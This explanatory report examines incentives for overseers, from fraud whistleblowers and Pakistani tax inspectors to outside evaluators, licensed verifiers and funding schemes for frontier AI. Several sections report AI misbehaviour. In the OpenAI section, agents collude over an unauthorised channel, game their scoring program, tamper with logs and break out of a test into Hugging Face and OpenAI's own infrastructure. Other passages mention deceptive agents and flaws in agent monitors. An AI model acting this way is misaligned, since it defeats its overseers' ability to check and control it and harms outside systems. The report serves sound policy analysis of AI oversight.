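Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice worse. Decision Science News reported research by Cain, Moore and Loewenstein in which advisers who disclosed a conflict could become more biased, because they felt that disclosing it gave them the right to be. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* adds that people find it hard to disregard bad advice, even when they know the adviser had a reason to give it.

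## Whistleblowers and tax inspectors paid by results

An overseer with no conflict of interest may still not look very hard for faults, like the salaried overseer in the toy model. Economists have measured what happens when people are paid for finding faults, in American fraud cases and among Pakistani tax inspectors. Their results are the strongest evidence against relying on overseers who have nothing to gain or lose.

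### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, looked for who first exposed large American frauds between 1996 and 2004. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then dropped the suits they considered frivolous, which were those that judges dismissed or that settled for under $3 million, along with a few others. That left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. These are alleged frauds, because most of the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

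The researchers read about 800 news articles on each case. They credit the exposure of Enron, for example, to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, although the press usually names an employee, Sherron Watkins. In 64 cases the company's own managers or directors revealed the problem. Other people exposed the remaining 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
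| Short sellers (investors who bet on a fall in the share price) | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Industry regulators and similar bodies | 13% |
| The press | 13% |
| Auditors | 11% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices share markets | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 5% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Shareholders exposed only five frauds, although Alchian and Demsetz's reasoning would make them the natural monitors because they are the residual claimants. Most shareholders have no inside information. A shareholder who exposes a fraud also lowers the value of his own shares, since prices fell by about 20% on average around the day the news came out. An ordinary stake in the company seems to be a weak incentive to report fraud.

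Salaried officials at industry regulators and the SEC together exposed 30 frauds, more than employees did. Industry regulators often collect useful information during their normal work, so access to information probably matters as well as reward. The figure for short sellers is less certain, because in 17 of their 22 cases the researchers inferred their role from unusually large bets against the company before the news.

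Auditors had good access but a reason to keep quiet. Half of the 16 auditors who exposed a fraud soon lost the client, compared with about 15% of auditors at companies where somebody else exposed it. They did not clearly gain new clients. Journalists fared better. Three years later, only one of the 17 whom the researchers traced had moved to a lesser job, compared with about a quarter of colleagues in similar posts.

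### Informants who share the recovered money

Under the American False Claims Act, a person with evidence that a company has defrauded the government can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. This matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 7 of 17 health-care frauds (41%), compared with 19 of 135 in other industries (14%). In three settled cases, the rewards were $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

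Elsewhere, employees had little to gain. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to bet against its shares until he realised this broke insider-trading rules. He then offered his information to a short seller, a lawyer, a newspaper and the government, but got only a small consulting contract. Of the whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties cut.

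Seven cases are a small sample for comparing industries. Dyck and colleagues checked whether employees speak up more in regulated industries, or in companies with fewer layers of management, and found that neither explained the difference. But frauds on the government may also be easier for staff to see, because a clerk can recognise a bill for treatment nobody received, while few employees can tell that a whole company's accounts are false.

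The researchers also looked for signs that large rewards encourage baseless claims, and found none. Their tests classed 13 of 30 suits against health-care companies as frivolous, compared with 272 of 471 against other companies. But shareholders brought those suits, so the figures are weak evidence of how many false reports informants made.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 sought to protect whistleblowers instead of rewarding them. It gave employees confidential ways to report accounting problems and made it harder to fire them for doing so. The share of exposures made by employees fell from 18% before the act to 13% after it, but the later period has only 38 cases, so the fall could be due to chance.

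Auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period. The act had stopped audit firms from consulting for the companies they audited and given independent directors the power to hire and fire them. Auditors also faced more legal liability by then, so independence may not explain the whole increase. Still, the rise suggests that removing a conflict of interest can increase detection without a bounty.

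### Paying tax inspectors by revenue

A randomised trial gives firmer evidence than a comparison between industries. *Tax Farming Redux* (Khan, Khwaja and Olken, 2016) reports a trial, run with the government of Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, of different ways to pay the people who assess and collect property tax. Each of the province's 482 tax districts, called circles, had a team of three on fixed, fairly low salaries. Inspectors could easily undercharge an owner in return for a bribe, for instance by recording a rented house as owner-occupied, which cut the tax by 90%.

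A public lottery put 218 circles into one of three bonus schemes over two years:

- **Revenue:** the team kept 20% to 40% of whatever it collected above a benchmark based on past years.
- **Revenue plus:** the team earned the same share, but gained or lost up to three quarters of its base salary according to how accurate its assessments were and how satisfied taxpayers were. An independent survey of about 12,000 properties measured both.
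- **Flexible bonus:** senior officials ranked the teams on revenue, accuracy, satisfaction and their own judgement, and paid the higher-ranked teams more.

The table compares second-year results for each scheme with those of circles that paid no bonus. The return is the extra revenue minus the bonuses, as a percentage of the bonuses. It is a range because there are two ways of choosing the comparison group.

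| Scheme | Extra revenue | Government's return |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 14% | 35% to 51% |
| Revenue plus | 10% | 14% to 28% |
| Flexible bonus | 6% (could be chance) | −14% to 0% |

The simplest scheme raised the most money. Teams under the flexible bonus received about as much in bonuses as the others, so higher pay alone does not explain the gain. Some other circles received the same progress reports and meetings as the revenue teams but no bonus, and their collections did not rise significantly.

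The money seems to have increased inspectors' honesty more than their effort. Inspectors did not report working longer hours. Most of the additional properties on the tax rolls were supposedly new, but 53% of the newly assessed ones dated from before 2011, and many were near properties that a collector had already visited. Khan and colleagues conclude that inspectors had probably known about these buildings and started declaring them when it paid to do so. An AI developer's staff may likewise already know about a hazard, so rewarding them for reporting it could matter more than rewarding them for searching.

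### Why bribes rose as well

Most owners in the bonus circles paid no more tax than before, but they reported that the going bribe for a property like theirs was about 594 rupees ($6) a year higher, or roughly a third. They also said people paid bribes more often. The estimate of the amount is imprecise, and it is based on what owners thought others paid, because few would answer questions about their own bribes.

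Khan and colleagues explain the increase with a model of bargaining. Suppose an owner owes 1,000 rupees in tax, and the inspector can hide all of it. Because of guilt and the risk of punishment, the inspector won't do it for less than 300 rupees. A bold owner would pay a bribe of up to 800, and a nervous one up to 350. If the bribe is set halfway between the inspector's minimum and the owner's maximum, the bold owner pays 550 and the nervous one 325.

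Now the inspector gets a bonus of 10% of the tax he collects. Hiding 1,000 rupees of tax costs him another 100, so his minimum bribe rises to 400. The bold owner pays a bribe of 600 and still pays no tax. The nervous owner will not pay 400, so they make no deal and the government gets its 1,000 rupees.

The results fit this pattern. Each bonus circle added or reassessed about 83 more properties than other circles did, only a few per cent of the properties on its rolls. Owners of reassessed properties paid much more tax but showed no rise in bribes. These properties tended to be valuable and were often commercial. A small number of honest assessments therefore produced nearly all the extra revenue, while many other owners paid larger bribes to keep inspectors quiet.

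Inspectors could also have overcharged people to earn larger bonuses. Khan and colleagues found no sign of this. Taxpayers were about as satisfied as elsewhere, appeals were no more common, and owners of reassessed properties paid roughly the right amount. Inspectors may have been restrained by the owners they taxed, who often had more influence and could get them transferred. Private tax collectors in earlier centuries, who kept part of what they raised, were notoriously unpopular.

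### Success, faults and accuracy

An overseer's reward can depend on the success of those she oversees, the faults she finds, or the accuracy of her report. A reward for success, such as an auditor's next contract or an employee's shares, encourages silence. It creates no false alarms, but it makes collusion cheap, because the company may not need to bribe an overseer who already gains when it does well.

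A reward for finding faults gives her a reason to look, but it can also lead her to report faults that do not exist. How often she does so depends on what triggers the payment. If every alarm earns $100 and costs $1 to write, she profits from raising as many as she can. If she is paid only for alarms that prove correct, she still profits on average from raising any with more than a 1% chance of being right. The False Claims Act discourages weak claims more strongly. The informant gets nothing unless the government recovers money, which took five to ten years in the cases Dyck and colleagues studied, and most informants risked their careers in the meantime.

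Inspectors paid by results may harass companies when even a false accusation does harm. An inspector who earns a share of fines can threaten a small company with a long investigation and offer to settle. Inspectors may also collude with companies when they can hide what they find, as in Punjab. A reward for reporting faults raises the bribe needed to keep an inspector quiet, but a company worth a trillion dollars could outbid almost any bonus a government would pay. Sending a second inspector whom the company can't identify would make bribery harder.

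A reward for accuracy pays as much for a correct all-clear as for a correct alarm, so it removes the motive for false alarms. But someone must independently establish the truth, and the overseen party can still offer the overseer more than the bonus. In Gujarat, auditors reported pollution much more honestly when they could earn an accuracy bonus. In Punjab, the revenue-plus scheme did not make tax assessments more accurate, and may have made them slightly less so. One likely reason is that correcting a single property's assessment cost the inspector a bribe and barely changed his team's accuracy score. He also received a share of revenue, which still rewarded overcharging, while the Gujarat auditors did not.

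### Rewarding accuracy about a rare catastrophe

An inspector's estimate of the chance that an AI system will cause a catastrophe is harder to check than a measurement of pollution or floor space, which is easy to repeat. Years may pass before anyone learns whether the estimate was correct.

Suppose an agency asks an inspector for the probability *x* that a new model will cause a disaster within ten years. It then pays her

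$1 million × (1 − (x − y)²)

where *y* is 1 if the disaster happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasters use this kind of formula because an honest answer earns the most on average. If the true probability is 1%, an inspector who says so can expect $990,100. One who answers zero without opening a file can expect $990,000. Weeks of careful work are therefore worth $100 to her.

A harsher formula could widen the gap, but only with a very large penalty after a disaster, and by then she might have retired or be unable to pay. Holding back most of her salary for ten years would help a little, but few good engineers would accept that.

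The agency also could not score a warning that succeeded. If the developer cancels the launch, no one finds out whether the model would have caused a disaster. The agency could score her answer only if the developer ignored her warning or she gave none.

A workable accuracy reward would have to use questions that can be answered sooner. An agency could pay an inspector when a second team reproduces a fault she reported, when she finds faults it has secretly planted, or when she correctly predicts a model's behaviour over the next month. Rahman's planted tests and Gujarat's repeat measurements follow the same principle. However, these methods reward inspectors for finding the kinds of fault that testers can think of, and an inspector who is good at that may still miss an unfamiliar danger. An insurer that must pay for the damage has a reason to avoid it even if nobody scores its forecasts.

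### American proposals for AI whistleblowers

Staff at AI companies often hold shares, so they can lose money by speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to promise never to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

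The leading U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would provide nearly the same protections and extend them to contractors. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

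Sayidali and colleagues think the wider definition matters because existing law mostly protects people who report illegal acts. They doubt that the law would clearly have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the government that a model might break out of a security test. One model did break out, and it reached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects whistleblowers only when they warn of catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies for protection. In October 2026 three members of the House introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers in workplaces under the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's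 *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

According to Senator Chris Coons (2025), the main remedies in Grassley's bill are reinstatement, back pay and compensation for people whose employers retaliate. These would reduce what whistleblowers stand to lose by speaking out, but would not pay them for reporting or make up for a fall in the value of their own shares. Experience after Sarbanes-Oxley gives some reason to doubt that protection from retaliation is enough.

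The solution used in health care would be hard to copy for AI, because a warning that prevents a disaster recovers no money to share with the whistleblower. Congress would have to fund a fixed prize and choose someone to judge whether the danger had been real.

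## Outside evaluators of frontier AI models

Staff at an AI company may keep quiet about a hazard because they own shares in the company or fear losing their jobs. An outside evaluator has neither reason to keep quiet, but it can't examine much unless the company grants it access.

Most outside evaluations of frontier models (the most capable ones of their time) start when the developer invites an evaluator. The two sides agree on what the evaluator will see, whether the developer will pay, and what the developer may cut from the findings. A summary often appears in the model's system card, the developer's description of the model's abilities and risks.

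METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release without pay (METR, 2026). Anthropic shared scores for this and other models on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answered a questionnaire, let METR interview one employee, and gave it ten working days with the model. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

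*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluation reports cover the auditor's identity, the scope of the work, the methods, the resources and access, the integrity of the process, and the arrangements for review. Readers need these details to judge how much to trust a clean result.

### Who evaluates, and who funds them

Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 from outside, or just over two per card.

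Different developers use the same few outside evaluators, some of which receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources and is more concentrated than chance would produce.

The study could map only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss private contracts. Counting evaluations gives a short test the same weight as weeks of investigation, and system cards leave out work that evaluators publish elsewhere, including METR's longest reports. Because funding is concentrated, a few donors could weaken much of the field by losing interest, but this concentration doesn't show that the results are biased.

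### METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI

The three organisations have different rules on taking developers' money. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Epoch AI tracks progress in AI and builds benchmarks.

| | METR | Apollo Research | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Nonprofit | Public benefit corporation | Nonprofit |
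| Payment from developers | None, but it accepts free use of their models | Generally asks for a market-rate fee | Charges for some projects, at consultants' rates or higher |
| Main safeguard | No donations from employees of frontier developers | No fee that depends on the result, and no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates | Control over what it publishes |

METR relies mainly on donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends charging for evaluations, arguing that evaluators deserve fair pay and that the field should grow into a normal industry. Apollo also bars anyone with a financial interest in a developer from working on that developer's evaluation. But an evaluator paid a flat fee can still want the next contract, which was the problem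 with Gujarat's pollution auditors.

Epoch's best-known paid work is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists OpenAI as a client for developing the benchmark in 2024 and 2025, and for two more FrontierMath projects in 2026. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high FrontierMath score for its o3 model. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, acknowledged that Epoch should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. None of this shows that OpenAI trained on them, but other developers had no such access, and readers of the early scores couldn't take OpenAI's involvement into account because they didn't know about it.

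Epoch also invests part of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It reasons that gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. That is sensible as a hedge, but it gives Epoch a small financial stake in the industry it measures.

Donors can have stakes too. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as lead investor, with Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. All three have ties to evaluators' funding:

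- Tallinn has given Epoch $600,000, and is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported both Epoch and METR.
- Moskovitz is a main funder of Coefficient Giving, Epoch's largest donor.
- Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which has supported both Epoch and METR.

So some of the money has come from people who invested in a developer. They may have sold or given away their shares since 2021, and the investment alone does not show that any of them has tried to influence a finding. METR's rule against donations from developers' employees does not cover investors who are not employees.

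Dependence on one donor may matter more. Coefficient Giving provided about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in donations for which Epoch lists amounts. An evaluator funded this way risks much more by losing one foundation's support than by angering a developer.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done. OpenAI initially allowed two days, then invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate.

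Their findings were embarrassing for OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate test environments used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a method of cheating on every task. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack.

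OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which focused on 7 to 13 July. According to METR's opening statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigation excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. METR could therefore describe how the agents behaved but not judge how well OpenAI had responded.

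The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They didn't have time to read all the transcripts, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's models to analyse them, including one that had played a minor part in the incident. In one case the analysis left out how plainly deceptive an agent had been. METR took no payment, but it used OpenAI computing worth roughly $400,000 at list prices.

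OpenAI's redactions mattered less than these limits. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from cuts noted in the text.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more access at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI in research. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

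METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's combined benchmark score, the speed-up was 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

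This was not simply a case of an evaluator defying a developer, because faster progress can attract investors as well as alarm people who worry about AI, and Anthropic sold shares to the public two weeks later. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is better evidence of independence. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the company gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

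The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. METR's review may have hastened that statement, but the company could have reached the same view without it.

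Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

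The reason Anthropic gave for the redactions is serious, since a recipe for faster AI research would be dangerous as well as valuable. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and Anthropic decided what to cut. METR's main protection was its right to tell readers that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on them.

Anthropic also cancelled one part of the work, METR's check of how the company divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. It did so midway through the check, before METR had reached any conclusion.

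### Unpaid but dependent on access

The terms changed considerably from one METR report to the next during 2026:

| METR's subject | Access | Developer's power over the text | What the developer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI, August) | Six days on site | Could redact | Nothing important beyond the cuts METR pointed out |
| Misalignment risks (Anthropic, October) | The internal risk report only | Could redact or veto publication | Nothing |
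| Research acceleration (Anthropic, November) | Eleven weeks of data and interviews | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they changed no conclusions during Anthropic's review of their text, which is reassuring about the review they published. However, a developer's veto over publication can mislead readers even if no text is changed. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews, four of them harsh, and the developer blocks three of the harsh ones. The public sees seven reviews, one of them harsh. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has blocked any reviews, but readers would struggle to find out if it had.

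Anthropic has since given up the veto. In October 2026 it began giving METR staff what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Six of them have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides which passages fall into them.

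Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the bank examiners who work inside the institutions they supervise. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. A bank can't remove its examiners. In the terms used for boards and trusts, METR has no control rights. It can't halt a release, demand a document or insist on staying, and its influence comes entirely from what it publishes.

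In the toy model, an unpaid evaluator still gains (*g*) from a mild report if it leads to another invitation. A research group that studies frontier models needs access to them, and its staff want interesting work. METR acknowledges that criticising a developer's redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Friendship may also make an evaluator more lenient. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. One member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Moore and colleagues' experiments suggest that disclosing such ties won't remove the bias.

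METR's record so far counts against the most pessimistic view. It criticised Anthropic's risk reports in May and again in November, and Anthropic gave it wider access between the two. METR's *Updates* announced about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so no developer can leave it short of money. A developer that shut METR out after a critical report would also attract suspicion. That protection is strongest while few organisations can do this work, because a developer with twenty competent evaluators to choose from could quietly invite the most lenient.

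### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press covered both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

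These statements don't show who is right. Someone can have good reasons for speaking to an evaluator and still share confidential information. A company that gives outsiders access needs confidentiality rules, but it can also use them as a pretext.

Whoever is right, other employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator are safest saying little. The evaluator may never learn what it missed, because a nervous engineer can seem much like one who has nothing to report. Written permission to answer an approved evaluator's questions without a manager's consent would reduce this uncertainty with little downside.

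### Do insiders know best?

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, says outside assessments can complement internal safety work but can't replace it, because internal teams know their systems deeply. It says outsiders can confirm a developer's results, test a model by other methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum's members decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessments go.

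Insiders clearly know more about a model than outsiders do. Outsiders often lack the exact version of the model or the developer's full testing record, so they may be unable to repeat a test. They can also overlook the software around a model. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, points out that a weaker model with better supporting software can outperform a stronger one. This is the loss of competence that Weiss warned of, and six days at OpenAI were not enough to overcome it.

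Knowing an AI system is different from judging the evidence about it. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The report's evidence included a staff survey, which METR thought was not very informative about overall risk because of its small sample and the way it framed and divided up the questions. The report also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

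In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company's progress was only about 2 times faster. These figures measure different things, since an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still wait days for a training run. But someone who judged the company's acceleration by how the work felt would have badly overestimated it.

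The August risk report points to a different weakness, which is that Anthropic lacked a strong reason to share its doubts. Its private version of the report was already close to METR's view, but the public version sounded more confident that the figure was below 2.

Outsiders can also find technical faults if they are given access. In March 2026, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI, also over three weeks. OpenAI says it has fixed the faults that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

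The developers' argument is therefore a good one against brief outside tests, but it gives little reason to leave the verdict to insiders, because outsiders with weeks of access and a narrow task found things that insiders had missed or played down. It is less clear how well outsiders would do on a much broader question, such as whether a model is safe to release.

### Paying evaluators from a common pool

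*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes ending direct payments from developers to assessors. Leading AI companies would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay the assessors. A company with annual capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million, in the range of what large American companies pay their auditors. Five such companies would contribute $50 million to $250 million in total.

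Assessors would have to meet entry requirements and move to another company after a set period. They would also have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face penalties.

Under the plan, evaluators that charge their clients, as Apollo does, would no longer fear losing a customer. The plan would also reduce the field's dependence on a few foundations. Gujarat combined its central pool with other measures, and the fund could copy one of them by having a second team redo some evaluations without warning.

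The proposed levy on capital spending would fall mainly on the companies that build data centres, because a developer that rents its computing has low capital spending of its own. Total spending on computing, rented or owned, would be a fairer base.

Rotating evaluators would sacrifice some expertise, and METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to answer even one question, with wide uncertainty in the answer. Long terms with a few overlapping members would preserve more of a team's knowledge but would also allow closer friendships with the lab's staff.

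A pooled fund would do little for an evaluator in METR's position. METR already takes no money from developers, and its difficulties in 2026 were a narrow scope, a cancelled check and missing evidence. A fund could help only if companies agreed in advance to admit whichever assessor it chose and to let an outside party rule on disputed redactions. Companies that join voluntarily could also leave after a bad report. A licensed verifier or a government inspector could instead have a legal right of entry. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

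## Licensed verifiers and liability insurers for AI developers

Several American proposals would license outside evaluators, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), and could give them the legal right of entry that METR lacks. The developer would usually still choose and pay its own verifier. Some critics would instead make developers buy liability insurance, so that the insurer checking them loses money when their AI does harm.

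### The case for private verifiers

In the IVO model, the government decides what result it wants, such as a low risk that a model will help someone build a biological weapon. Private organisations propose ways of checking for that result, and the government licenses those whose methods seem adequate. Each developer then hires a licensed verifier. If a verifier does poor work, the government can withdraw its licence.

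AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticizes this approach and names its main supporters. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls it "regulatory markets", in which developers must pay for oversight from private regulators that answer to the government. The policy analyst Dean Ball compares his version, "private governance", to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into a model law.

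They argue mainly that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that the technology will soon overtake any rule fixed in advance. They think private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and that competition would push them to improve their methods. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, for not writing any one testing method into law. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill for the same reason.

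The claim about competence is plausible, since METR's small team found faults that Anthropic and OpenAI had missed. The claim about competition is weaker, because verifiers would compete for developers' business, and a developer may prefer the quickest or least demanding verifier. Competition raises standards only if the government can tell good verification from bad.

### The FRONTIER Act, Connecticut and California

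The federal bill would oblige the largest developers to hire a verifier. The two state schemes offer legal advantages to developers that earn certification.

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Connecticut pilot | California's SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects and pays the verifier | The developer | Typically the developer | Typically the developer |
| Who licenses verifiers | A new under secretary in the Commerce Department | The state consumer-protection department, which may approve up to five | The state attorney general |
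| What the developer gets | It meets a legal duty | Help in court, but not full protection | Protection from lawsuits over harm |
| Status in December 2026 | Not law; a revised version is before Congress | Law since spring 2026 | Failed |

The government controls verifiers' licences, but the July bill's section on verification doesn't limit a developer's freedom to dismiss its verifier and hire another licensed one. Under the state schemes, a dissatisfied developer could presumably also switch verifiers, or do without certification.

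LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* showed the July bill waiting in a House committee. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan's revised version still relies on IVOs, as does a rival Senate bill. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her, has not formally joined the new one. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July version would have stopped states from imposing new auditing duties on developers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

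The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires an IVO for any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The IVO reports at least every six months on whether the developer controls catastrophic risks adequately, including risks from models it uses only internally. It can recommend corrections, and the developer has 14 days to answer. An IVO can't halt a release, but if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model.

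These rules would solve several of METR's problems. The developer must show its IVO unredacted records or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The IVO sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't suppress it. The developer can redact the public version, but the under secretary can review the redactions.

Developers will start hiring auditors before any of this becomes law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment that includes independent audits. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) gives 31 December as the deadline for hiring the auditors. The commitment is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety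 Control Deadlines* (2026), and no federal law yet requires these auditors to hold a licence.

### When developers choose their own verifier

AI Frontiers' essay objects that a verifier chosen and paid by the developer has a financial reason to be lenient. Rating agencies have the same conflict of interest when bond issuers pay them. Supporters of IVOs have answers involving fees, rotation and the threat of losing a licence.

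The July bill sets stricter fee rules for a second kind of auditor than for IVOs. Large developers must also hire this auditor each year to check whether they follow their own safety framework. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the under secretary, who must require IVOs to report their sources of funding. Even a verifier paid a fixed fee has an interest in being hired again the next year.

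In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should disclose all financial relationships and work on standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They would require a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

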